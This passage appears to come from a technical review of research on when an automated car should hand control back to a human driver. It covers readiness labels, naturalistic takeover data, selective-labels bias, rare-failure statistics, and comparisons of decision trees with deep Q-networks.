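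The intention label is harder to connect with readiness. The alarm was false in six of every 15 events, so a driver who did not press the buttons might have been absorbed in her phone, or might have looked up, seen that the road was clear and rightly left the automation on. The researchers also told the volunteers that they remained responsible for safety throughout, which is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. The researchers planned to build the predictions into a safety controller.

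### Readiness in the eyes of other people

Human raters can rate the readiness of drivers who never take over. Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, used raters because they wanted recordings of people in a real car, a Tesla Model S on Californian freeways, where they could not stage dangerous takeovers. They cut recordings of 11 drivers into 260 clips of 30 seconds. Five people who knew Tesla's system then rated the driver's readiness from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video.

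One rater rarely gave more than a 3, while another gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. Deo and Trivedi corrected for this by matching each rater's scale to the others', then averaged the ratings into what they call the observable readiness index. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, reliability after the correction was 0.58 for a single rater and 0.87 for the average of all five. But only 20 of the clips had all five raters. The other clips had two each, and the reliability of their average was 0.77.

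An LSTM, the type of sequence network that also appears in the Allstate patent, learned to predict the index from two seconds of gaze, hand, posture and foot data. It was off by 0.449 points on average, compared with about one point when it used foot data alone. Hand and gaze data were about equally useful on their own and much more useful together. For example, when a driver drank from a bottle with his eyes on the road, a model that used only gaze overestimated his readiness, while one that used only hands underestimated it.

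The raters agreed fairly well but could still be wrong. They tended to give lower ratings to drivers who glanced over their right shoulder, possibly because they took the glances for conversation with a passenger. Careful drivers make the same movement before changing lanes, so a network that learned to mark it down could needlessly refuse to hand back control. Raters who had not seen a driver asleep would probably give him a 4 or 5 if he gripped the wheel just after waking. The drivers in the clips did not have to respond to takeover requests, so nobody knows whether those who scored 4 would have driven better than those who scored 2.

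### One takeover with two labels

Using measured outcomes avoids the raters' guesswork, but different cut-offs can still lead to different judgements of the same takeover, just as different raters can. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 140 metres ahead and requests a takeover. The driver takes control after 2.4 seconds, by which time the car has covered 48 metres. She brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops after another 67 metres, 25 metres short of the lorry, without leaving her lane.

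The next table applies both sets of rules. It uses DeepTake's actual limits, but the Michigan limits are invented because those cut-offs depend on means and standard deviations.

| | Her takeover | Michigan rule | DeepTake rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to take control** | 2.4 s | Bad above 3.2 s | Fastest class below 2.6 s |
| **Strongest acceleration** | 3 m/s² | Bad above 6 m/s² | Not used |
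| **Lowest time to collision** | 4.1 s | Bad below 1 s | Not used |
| **Sideways movement** | 0 m | Not used here | Low quality below 3.5 m |
| **Label** | | Good | Low quality |

She did nothing dangerous, and on a motorway with the next lane full, stopping might have been the best choice. A network trained on DeepTake's quality labels would still learn to rate drivers like her as poor performers. As with labels from a gaze rule, more training data would only make the network more confident in that rating.

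The Michigan rule had flaws too. In situations that required staying in lane, it ignored the time to collision, so a driver who held the lane but came within half a second of a collision could count as good. It also penalised strong acceleration, which may be necessary to avoid a cyclist.

The Michigan rule takes its limits from the sample, so a driver's result also depends on the other drivers tested. If a group of students had a mean reaction time of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6, their limit would be 3.2 seconds. For a group of older drivers with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9, it would be 4.6 seconds. A reaction time of 4 seconds would count against a student but not an older driver, although at 20 metres per second both would have travelled 80 metres towards the lorry.

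To give labels the same meaning everywhere, an engineer could measure the remaining safety margin, such as how much harder the driver could have braked before hitting the lorry. Du and colleagues call for a standard set of measures and suggest combining driving data with ratings and video. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) still described a clear and objective standard of readiness as hard to define.

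### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Reaction time is the easiest thing to measure, and both the Michigan rule and DeepTake use it. But average takeover times vary widely between studies. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite averages of 0.87 seconds to brake, 19.8 seconds to respond to a countdown, and 40 seconds to stabilise the car. Much of that range comes from different definitions of takeover, since a driver can brake long before she has the car under steady control.

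The same researchers summarise an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies, which found that people take over sooner when the situation is urgent, when they are not holding a phone or other device, and when the request includes a sound or vibration. Faster takeovers are not always better, however. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues that Deo and Trivedi describe, drivers who got five seconds' warning reacted faster than those who got seven but took over less well, so a cut-off on reaction time alone would have favoured the worse takeovers. Louw and colleagues, whom Pakdamanian and colleagues also cite, found that takeover time and quality seemed to be independent.

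When a car sets a time budget, the longest times in the range matter most. If some drivers need 40 seconds to steady the car, a ten-second budget gives them control while they are still recovering. An outcome label that covers only the first few seconds would leave out their later mistakes.

### The hazard and the distraction

A July 2026 experiment at Villanova University suggests that takeovers depend more on the hazard than on what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over in a simulator when a pedestrian stepped into the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. Each driver faced each hazard three times, once with nothing else to do, once during a conversation and once during a spoken memory task.

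The researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first movement of the wheel or a pedal until the driver had passed the hazard or stopped. Without a second task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crashed car. In the pedestrian scenario, the memory task changed the time by 0.05 seconds and the conversation changed it by 0.4 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. Drivers also braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian.

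Part of the difference comes from the hazards themselves. A pedestrian who keeps moving makes the driver wait, so a longer manoeuvre is not necessarily a worse one. Timing also began only at the driver's first action, which leaves out the time needed to put down a phone and look up. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, too seldom to capture a quick correction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the hazard affects the manoeuvre, but weaker evidence that distraction is harmless.

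It does fit the Michigan result, in which three facts about the situation gave nearly as high an F1 score as all 37 features together. Azimi and colleagues suggest that cars should give earlier or more urgent warnings for pedestrians than for stationary obstacles. But a classifier that mostly recognises difficult situations may do little to distinguish an alert driver from a drowsy one in the same situation.

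Azimi and colleagues expected the memory task to make drivers sweat more, but the average number of skin responses fell from 4.9 without a task to about 2.0 with it. Drivers also rated the memory task as less demanding than having nothing to do. The researchers suggest that watching an automated car and waiting for it to fail may be a strain in itself, or that the drivers may have neglected the memory task and watched the road.

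This is a reason to be cautious about reusing the Michigan forest, whose three most important features came from skin conductance. In the Michigan study, every driver had a game to play and none had to watch the road. If the same sweat response can come from effort in one setting and from anxious waiting in another, a forest trained in the first could misjudge drivers in the second.

### The first seconds after the handover

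The random forest and DeepTake both make their prediction before the driver acts. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, which criticises models that stay fixed during a takeover, cites the Michigan forest's F1 of 64% as a sign of how uncertain the first three seconds after a handover are. This misreads the result, because the forest used data from the three seconds before the takeover request. The figure shows that it is hard to predict a takeover from the driver's earlier state, but not how well a model could do with data from the start of the takeover itself.

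The paper's own model does track the driver's actions. It simulates a driver with a few human limits: errors in judging distance, a strong aversion to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. The software runs many copies of this driver with different values for these limits, and gives more weight to the copies whose paths match what the real driver has just done. If the real driver starts braking later than expected, copies with long delays gain weight, and the model predicts a worse outcome for the next moments.

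The researchers tested the method on 41 volunteers, who sat in a full-size car cockpit and had to move around roadworks on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h. It caught more of the dangerous takeovers than versions that did not adapt, and gave earlier warnings. Like the driver-matching method in Allstate's companion patent, it comes too late to decide whether to hand over control, but it could still help a car correct a bad start or take control back. A car could use a classifier like the Michigan forest before the handover and an adaptive model afterwards.

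### New drivers and real danger

A carmaker cannot train a classifier on every customer before selling the car, so the most useful test uses drivers who were not in the training data.

| Study | People | Data | Were the test drivers new to the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, measured driving | 129 | 828 takeovers | Yes, about 13 at a time |
| Du and colleagues, self-ratings | 102 recruited | 684 takeovers | Not stated |
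| Pakdamanian and colleagues | 17 | 765 events | Yes in cross-validation, unclear in the final test |
| Deo and Trivedi | 11 | 260 clips | Three of the six |

The Michigan study with measured driving has the best design. Du and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other nine. Test data still leaked into the classifier's development in two minor ways. The researchers scaled the features using everyone's data, including the test drivers', and they chose the three-second window after comparing test results for all 30 windows. The second leak can hardly have mattered, because the average F1 over all windows was only one point lower than the F1 for the chosen window.

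DeepTake is less clear about how the data were split. Pakdamanian and colleagues report dividing them at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also report keeping each person in only one group during cross-validation, but don't say whether they did the same for the final test. Each ten-second window contained 2,560 readings, and there were about two million readings in all. If readings from one takeover were in both the training and the test data, a network could have scored well by recognising that takeover.

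The questionnaires would also make individual drivers identifiable, since few of the 17 can have shared the same gender, stress score and workload score. But an ordinary random forest, which would easily have matched near-identical readings, reached only 44% on takeover time. This is evidence against the crudest kind of leak, but DeepTake's 93% still has no obvious explanation.

Even a perfect split between training and test data only tests a model on new people similar to those it was trained on. The Michigan students were between 18 and 38, and the DeepTake volunteers between 18 and 30. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Gold, Happee and Bengler, who fitted it to 753 takeovers from six experiments and tested it on 729 from five others. It used ordinary regression on the time budget, the traffic, the driver's age and a few other variables. It predicted takeover time, time to collision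 and the probability of a crash accurately, and braking moderately well. These results from five new experiments are in some ways more convincing than a network's 93% accuracy in one.

Real danger is harder to reproduce. The volunteers knew that they could not get hurt, and some had money at stake in a game. They also had far more practice than most drivers will get. DeepTake's volunteers faced 45 events in an hour, while the owner of a Level 3 car may go for weeks without a takeover request. The Michigan simulator did not move, so the students could not feel the acceleration that was used to help rate their takeovers. Simulator data alone cannot show whether fear and the feel of the car would make real drivers more careful or make them freeze.

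None of these classifiers learned from drivers who had been asleep when the request came, although those drivers cause the most trouble for fixed rules. The volunteers with the adaptive model had to arrive well rested. Outcome labels could correct the fixed rules' weakness with sleeping drivers only if the training data included some. Researchers could study them safely in a simulator, but would need enough volunteers who can fall asleep in it to learn how the first minute after waking differs from the second.

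## Correcting the labels with data from real roads

Recordings from real roads capture driving in real danger, which simulators lack. They can also expose wrong labels if takeovers of the relevant kind occur and someone can tell how well the driver handled them.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars had Level 2 systems, and the drivers often took over without being asked to. The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that can drive the car itself or log what the factory system does. The factory system was in use in about two-thirds of the clips. The researchers recorded some of the drives themselves around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users contributed others. People who install such software are unlikely to be typical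 drivers.

Each clip lasts 20 seconds, and the assistance switches off halfway through. The clip combines a video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedals and surrounding traffic. It has no video of the driver, so it can show how a takeover went but not whether the driver had been looking at the road beforehand.

### Sorting the clips by rule and by eye

A driver may switch off the assistance to turn left or to avoid a crash, but only the second case shows much about how drivers handle danger. Wang and Zhou therefore used fixed rules to flag likely turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, based on steering, road curvature, turn signals and speed. Reviewers then watched the full clips alongside the sensor data and sorted the clips by what they could see. For instance, a turn signal alone was not enough to classify a clip as a lane change.

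| Category | What the clip shows | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| **Continued driving** | The car stays in its lane or follows another vehicle, with no separate manoeuvre | 6,329 |
| **Turning** | The car turns at a junction or leaves the through road | 4,192 |
| **Stopping for traffic control** | The car slows for a red light, stop sign or stop line | 3,090 |
| **Changing lanes** | The car crosses into another lane, merges or diverges | 2,581 |
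| **Atypical** | The scene is unusual, the data are faulty or the evidence is insufficient | 254 |

Uncertain clips went into the "atypical" category, and the main analysis uses 6,206 clips of continued driving.

Wang and Zhou do not report how often reviewers overruled the rules. They plot the rules' precision, the share of flagged clips that were flagged correctly, but give no figures for it in the text. Precision also does not count events the rules missed, such as a turn that no rule flagged. Wang and Zhou say that reviewers checked every clip in the main analysis, but they do not say whether reviewers checked every clip they left out. If a rule mistook an emergency swerve for a lane change and nobody watched the clip, it is still mislabeled.

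Reviewers make mistakes too. When members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, their answers matched for 258 of them (79.4%). Cohen's kappa was 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team did not record who labelled which clip, so some reviewers may have been checking their own work. The reviewers were also judging something visible on the road, and they would probably disagree more often about whether a driver was ready, which is harder to see.

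Researchers can also ask drivers why they intervened. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, had commuters explain their interventions in voice notes, then labelled the notes by hand. If a note was missing or incomplete, they labelled the intervention from the car's data when the reason was obvious, and otherwise marked it "unknown". This method can capture reasons that no sensor recorded, though not hazards that the driver never noticed.

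### What happened after the drivers stepped in

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, typically by only 0.08 seconds. This order is partly due to the cars' design, since pressing the brake often switches the system off.

The danger often grew for a while after the takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts had eased within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five.

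This does not mean the drivers made things worse. Time to collision is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*, and Wang and Zhou show that it rises only while the car is slowing relative to the vehicle ahead at more than *c*²/*s*. Suppose a driver takes over 40 metres behind a lorry moving at constant speed and is closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. To make it rise at once, she would have to brake at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. If she brakes at 2, she stops closing after five seconds with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision first dips to 3.9 seconds. A rule that treated every such dip as a bad takeover would mislabel a competent driver.

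Wang and Zhou also point out that their data cannot show how a conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on. A takeover that ended with a small gap may have prevented a crash.

The opposite error occurs when the log fails to record a near miss. The researchers reviewed 749 takeovers with at least one of nine warning signs, such as hard braking, a low time to collision or drifting towards the edge of the lane. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the log, appeared late or did not match the logged position and speed. If the vehicle is missing from the log, software cannot calculate a time to collision, and the case reaches a reviewer only if it has another warning sign. A driver who narrowly missed the vehicle without braking hard could count as having taken over well.

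The log may even fail in the situations that matter most. If a car's sensors do not detect a vehicle, the assistance system may keep driving towards it, and the same failure would leave the near miss out of the training data. The recordings do not show which component was at fault in the 97 cases, so it is unclear how often this happened. But a low time to collision is an obvious outcome label, and a better cut-off would not help when the measurement is missing.

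### Who takes over without being asked

Drivers who step in on their own initiative are not a random sample of drivers or of situations. Wang and Zhou studied 1,887 episodes in which a car with its assistance on was closing on a vehicle ahead. In 308 of them, the assistance switched off within three seconds. They measured the urgency of each approach by dividing the closing speed by the gap. They then used a model of human braking to calculate how urgent the approach would have been if a typical driver had controlled the speed for the past second.

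The odds of the assistance switching off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second by which the real approach was more urgent than the modelled one. This difference in urgency adds little to a prediction that already uses the gap and the closing speed, but the association suggests that drivers tend to step in when the car brakes less than they would.

Drivers have to notice a problem before they take over, so the recorded takeovers contain too many alert drivers and too many situations that the car was handling badly. A driver who sleeps through the whole approach does not take over and produces no clip. A classifier trained on these data could learn a lot about how attentive drivers brake while learning very little about how to identify unready ones.

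Researchers can avoid this selection by choosing when to ask drivers to take back control. In some experiments on real roads, they have told distracted drivers to resume control while cameras recorded the drivers' faces, hands and feet. But they can only do this when the road is safe enough, so the sample lacks dangerous situations.

### Takeovers that never happened

When a car refuses a takeover, nobody finds out how the driver would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A judge has to release a defendant for the court to learn whether he would return for his hearing.

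Outcomes can therefore help correct the label when a driver is wrongly given control, but not when the car wrongly keeps it. If a driver gets control and nearly hits something, the validator in the Allstate patent can change the label from "driver" to "car". If the car keeps control and stops without incident, the outcome seems to confirm the label "car", even if the driver was wide awake. In the earlier example with 10,000 takeover requests, the rule gave control to 9,100 drivers, including 300 who had just woken up, and refused 900, including 200 who were ready. Enough outcomes could reveal the mistake of giving control to drivers who had just woken up, but the 200 refusals would still look correct however many outcomes were collected.

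Each retraining can make the car more cautious. Suppose a few ready drivers have bad luck, such as another car swerving at them just after they take over. Their labels change to "car", and the retrained classifier may start to refuse similar drivers. Those drivers then don't take over, so they produce no outcomes that could reverse the change.

The missing outcomes also distort testing. Doctors call a related problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart patients, cites evidence that scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate its performance. An engineer who scored the handover rule only on drivers who got control would find it right in 8,800 of 9,100 cases, or 96.7%. Its accuracy over all 10,000 requests is 95%, and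 the engineer's results would omit the drivers it needlessly refused.

D'Amour (2025) ran into the problem while helping a company automate small loans, as he describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. He could easily check an algorithm that was stricter than the loan officers, because the records showed whether the borrowers it would have rejected had repaid. But he had no repayment data for applicants whom the officers had rejected and the algorithm would have accepted.

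Suppose a new handover classifier would give control to 150 of the 900 drivers the rule refused, and would otherwise make the same decisions. In the first harm table, a successful takeover causes 1 unit of harm and a stop causes 10, so each of the 150 who is ready saves 9 units. Each one who is unready adds 90. The new classifier could save as much as 1,350 units or add as much as 13,500. As D'Amour explains, the width of such a range depends on how often the new system would accept a case that the old one refused, so more driving under the old rule would not narrow it.

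Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the cases it underrepresents. If a car gave control to only one in five drivers of a certain kind, an engineer could count each of their outcomes five times. This would fail if the car never gave control to drivers of that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual corrections assume every case has some chance of entering the sample, and that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels.

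A fixed rule makes needless refusals especially hard to find because it always treats the same readings the same way. Judges are less consistent, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use the differences between them to compare an algorithm's decisions with theirs. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would not, so researchers can see what happens in those cases. In a fleet that runs one rule, every car makes the same decision on the same readings, so engineers can't make this kind of comparison. The same consistency does make the rule easy to test and to check after a crash.

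A separate problem arises when the data don't show why an outcome is missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates only if every kind of case has some chance of being observed and the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing. A rule-based car can meet the second condition by logging everything its rule used, but it violates the first because it always refuses to hand over control in certain cases, so their outcomes are never observed. When drivers take over unasked, the second condition is more likely to fail, because they may be responding to something the sensors didn't record.

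### Proving that failures are rare

Even when the car does give control, a blind spot may take a long time to show up. If each takeover fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* takeovers all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough failure-free takeovers to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

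The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without the complication can therefore rule out only risks above 3%.

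Suppose a blind spot occurs in one takeover in 1,000, and the driver fails in one in ten of those. The blind spot then causes one failure in 10,000 takeovers. To show that the failure rate is below this, engineers would need about 30,000 takeovers without a failure, of which only about 30 would be in the blind spot.

| Takeovers observed | Expected number in the blind spot | Chance that none of them fails |
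|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 6,206 (Wang and Zhou's main analysis) | 6 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 5% |

Engineers may also see a failure without finding its cause. If ordinary takeovers fail once in 1,000, the 30,000 takeovers will contain about 30 ordinary failures and three from the blind spot. An engineer who groups the cases by speed or weather will probably overlook the pattern, but grouping them by time since waking will show three failures in a group of 30 takeovers, which stands out clearly.

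If each car makes one takeover request a week, a fleet of 577 cars needs a year to make 30,000 requests, and one driver would need 577 years to receive that many. A system that corrects itself separately for each driver, as the Allstate patent proposes, therefore could not realistically find such a rare blind spot unless it pooled data from many drivers.

With real data, engineers need more takeovers than the formula gives. Repeated takeovers by one driver are not independent, so 30,000 takeovers by a few hundred people provide less evidence than one takeover each by 30,000 people. If the outcome measure misses 30% of failures, engineers need about 43,000 apparently failure-free takeovers instead of 30,000. If they retrain the classifier halfway through, the earlier takeovers are evidence about the old version of the system.

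An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Suppose 30 recently woken drivers take over on a test track and none of them fails. The upper limit on their failure rate is about 10%. An engineer who used that figure to be safe would estimate readiness at about 90%, just under the 91% threshold, and the car would not hand control to any of them. If the engineer instead treated all failure rates as equally likely before the test, the average estimate after 30 successes would be about 3%, and the car would hand over control. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in this way when later decisions rely on them. It recommends starting from everything already known, which here could include simulator results for sleepy drivers. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits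 compounds the pessimism.

### Ways to get the missing answers

Shadow running is an easy first step. The car runs a new classifier alongside the old rule and logs what the classifier would have decided, without acting on it. This puts nobody in extra danger and identifies the drivers to whom only the new classifier would have given control, such as the 150 in the example above. The logs can't show what would have happened if those drivers had taken control, but engineers can use them to choose which refusals to investigate.

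Reviewers can then watch the cases in which the classifier and the rule disagree. If that happens in 1% of 30,000 takeovers, they have 300 clips to watch, or 15 hours at three minutes each. The cameras must also film the driver, which further reduces privacy. Reviewers may still miss the worst cases, because a classifier that has learned the rule's mistakes will agree with the rule when it makes them. Adding 300 random clips from the cases in which the two agree would help only a little. If a shared mistake occurs once in 1,000 takeovers, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 clips would contain it.

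Engineers could also recreate refused takeovers in a simulator, using the logged traffic and a volunteer driver. This would show whether the takeover succeeded, but for a different person or for the same person on a different day. In *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), volunteers wore a sensor wristband and answered short surveys for a week before a simulator session. Stable differences between people accounted for about 82% of the variation in one measure of heart rhythm during sleep, but only 15% of the variation in self-rated sleep quality, which varied mostly from day to day. A driver who does well in the simulator after a good night's sleep may therefore have been unready when the car refused the takeover.

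Once someone suspects a particular blind spot, a deliberate test is far more efficient. Volunteers could nap in a moving car on a closed track and take over just after waking, with a professional driver at a second set of controls. Thirty such takeovers without a failure would provide as much evidence about the blind spot as 30,000 ordinary ones on the road. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 300 without a failure. These tests are expensive, and the professional's presence may make the volunteers feel safer than they would on a motorway. The tests also don't help find blind spots that nobody has thought of.

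The most direct remedy for selective labels is to randomly give control to some of the drivers the rule would refuse. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial of two systems in use can narrow the range of possible results for a third that has never made a live decision. A carmaker could run two handover thresholds on different cars and use the outcomes to assess a new classifier.

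The expected harm of a trial depends on which drivers are given control. If the carmaker believes that 85% of a group of drivers are ready, the values from the first harm table give an expected harm of 15.85 units for handing over and 10 for stopping. Thirty trial handovers would therefore add about 176 units if the belief is correct. If 98% of the group are in fact ready, each handover saves about 7 units, and the carmaker would have a reason to stop refusing them. However, those units stand for injuries, and the people in other cars have not agreed to take part. A carmaker could limit the danger by running the trial only at low speed on quiet roads, but it would then learn little about motorways. For drivers with their eyes closed, the expected harm is so high that no such trial would be defensible, so the carmaker would not discover any needless refusals among them.

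## A hand-written decision tree compared with a learned policy

In a simulator, a program can try takeovers that would be too dangerous on a real road, such as giving control to a driver whose eyes are closed. It can learn from the resulting crashes, so nobody has to label each situation with whether the driver or the car should be in control. In 2021, students at Delft University of Technology compared this approach with hand-written rules on a problem from MEDIATOR, a European Union project that ran from 2019 to 2023.

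### What MEDIATOR set out to build

MEDIATOR aimed to develop a system that continuously compares the driver with the automation and gives control to whichever is fitter to drive. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute that coordinated the project, describes three modes. In the first, the driver monitors the road throughout. In the second, "driver standby", the driver may look away briefly but must be able to resume driving, much as at Level 3. In the third, the driver may sleep.

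One module monitors the driver and another monitors the automation. Both mostly output times, such as the seconds until the driver is fit to drive or until the automation stops being fit. According to SWOV, the automation module predicts a fitness score and looks for when it falls below a cut-off. The system would therefore contain fixed thresholds even if every later step were learned.

The decision logic takes these times as input. It detects an event that calls for action, selects the action, and then monitors how the action goes. Suppose the car will leave the motorway in 60 seconds and the driver needs 20 seconds to put away a laptop. The logic could suggest a takeover now, make the suggestion more urgent if the driver ignores it, and stop the car if the driver is still not ready near the exit.

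CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the final summary of the MEDIATOR project on the EU's research portal, reports trials with over 200 participants and six prototypes, two of them vehicles. It claims that the system could reduce driver distraction by up to 40%, and estimates that it could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside German towns in 2019, assuming it is 50% effective. The summary does not specify whether rules or a learned policy made the decisions in the test vehicles, and much of the benefit may come from the displays. According to TU Delft's *MEDIATOR* page, the university's team contributed reinforcement-learning algorithms for these decisions, but the direct comparisons with rules come from bachelor's projects.

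### How a deep Q-network learns

The students modelled the handover as a Markov decision process. Vermunt (2020) had done the same in a master's thesis for the project, *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*. At each time step, the program receives the current state, which includes the driver's activity and the time until the automation fails. It picks an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state.

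A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and the best actions after that. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that stopping earns −10, while waiting one second earns −1 and leads to a state where a handover is worth 20. With γ at 0.99, waiting is worth −1 + 0.99 × 20, or 18.8, so the program learns to wait. It discovers such values by acting at random at first and then choosing the action with the highest estimate more and more often.

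The hand-written alternative, a decision tree, is a fixed series of questions with an action at the end of each branch.

### When the automation becomes unfit

*Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation* (Bakos, 2021) stud ​ies a car that can drive itself at Level 4 until it leaves its permitted conditions or a sensor fails. The program can do nothing, suggest a switch to the driver or the automation, enforce either switch, or make an emergency stop. It receives 11 inputs, including the time until the driver and the automation each become fit or unfit to drive, the driver's activity and response to the last suggestion, and a risk level for both the driver and the automation.

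The simulated driver needs five or ten time steps to get ready, depending on the activity, and gets closer to ready only when the program suggests a takeover. The driver accepts a suggestion 80% of the time, rejects it 10% of the time and otherwise does not respond. Each step has a 10% chance of an accident while an unfit driver or an unfit automated system is in control, and no chance otherwise. Over ten high-risk steps, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, although Bakos expected an accident to be overwhelmingly likely.

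The first version of the reward penalised accidents and high risk, and rewarded low risk and reaching the end of the drive. The program did not learn to get the driver's approval before switching, and it made many unnecessary suggestions. Bakos added rewards and penalties to correct this, then ran the tree and two trained networks through 5,000 simulated drives each. One of the networks was an extended version with two standard improvements, one of which replays the most informative experiences more often.

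| | Decision tree | Basic DQN | Extended DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drives with an accident** | 64 | 894 | 130 |
| **Drives completed** | 881 | 320 | 4 |
| **Switches to the driver with approval** | 100% | 22% | 58% |
| **Emergency stops that were justified** | 100% | 81% | 57% |
| **Average time to decide, in steps** | 6.0 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

The extended network decided fastest, probably because it so often chose to stop. It completed four drives and crashed in 130, so the other 4,866 presumably ended in an emergency stop. By Bakos's criteria, 43% of its stops, or about 2,100, were unjustified.

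Some of these measures favour the tree by design. It switches only after the driver approves, so it was guaranteed to score 100% on approval. The share of unsafe actions is a flawed measure for all three, because it counts a suggested takeover as unsafe if the driver is not ready yet, even though suggestions are the only way to get this driver ready. The tree did best on accidents and completed drives, which have neither problem.

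Bakos concludes that a DQN cannot learn a suitable policy from a reward based on intuition. But the tree also collected more reward than the networks did, which is evidence against this explanation, as Bakos acknowledges in the discussion. If the reward had favoured bad driving, a successful learner should have driven worse than the tree and scored higher. Instead, training failed to find a policy that scored even as high as the tree, which suggests that the problem lies in the algorithm or the training.

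The reward may still have made learning harder, because parts of it depended on conditions that rarely occurred together. To prepare a driver who needs five steps, the program has to suggest a takeover five times. A program that chooses at random among six actions would make that suggestion five times in a row in only one of 7,776 attempts, and it must then switch control while it has the driver's approval. It would probably have tried an emergency stop long before that.

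The networks did worse than the tree despite extensive tuning. Bakos ran more than 200 training experiments with different rewards and searched over the network's settings, but mentions no comparable tuning of the tree. However, the search favoured settings that produced long drives, and drive length is only loosely related to safety. The tree also had an advantage because its author had built the simulator and knew when the risk would rise, while the networks had to learn this by trial and error.

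### When the driver asks for a change

Latoškinas got a more favourable result on a narrower decision in *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving*. The driver requests manual driving or a particular level of automation, and the program can do nothing, reject the request, shift to the best available level, suggest that level, or prepare the driver for a takeover. Each drive lasts 108 seconds at 100 km/h.

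A fixed formula chooses the best available level. It excludes levels that the automation cannot provide and, if the driver is unfit, manual driving and Level 2. It then picks the remaining level closest to the request. Neither the tree nor the network could therefore make a shift that the simulator defined as unsafe, so the reward was needed mainly to train the network for comfort and speed. Its penalties included 10 points for failing to grant a request that the car could have granted, 1 point for preparing the driver unnecessarily, and half a point for doing nothing while a request was waiting.

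The simulated driver is tired from the start in a quarter of the drives and needs 5, 10 or 20 seconds to get ready after a distracting task. The chance of accepting a suggestion starts at 80% and falls by 25 percentage points for each level between the suggestion and the request. (The printed formula takes the minimum of this number and zero, which must be a slip for the maximum.)

Latoškinas tested both policies on a million drives:

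| | Decision tree | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe shifts** | 0 | 0 |
| **Uncomfortable drives** | 0 | 14 |
| **False rejections** | 0 | 6,119 |
| **Average time to settle a request** | 5.00 s | 4.52 s |
| **Longest time** | 40 s | 63 s |
| **Average reward** | 18.46 | 18.67 |
| **Lowest reward** | 8 | −104 |

The network was about half a second faster on average, but its worst cases were much worse. Latoškinas puts its failures at roughly 0.09% of all actions. Each drive contains one request and about seven actions, so false rejections may have affected as many as 0.6% of requests, or one in 160. In some of these cases, the network probably refused needlessly to hand control to a driver who wanted to take over.

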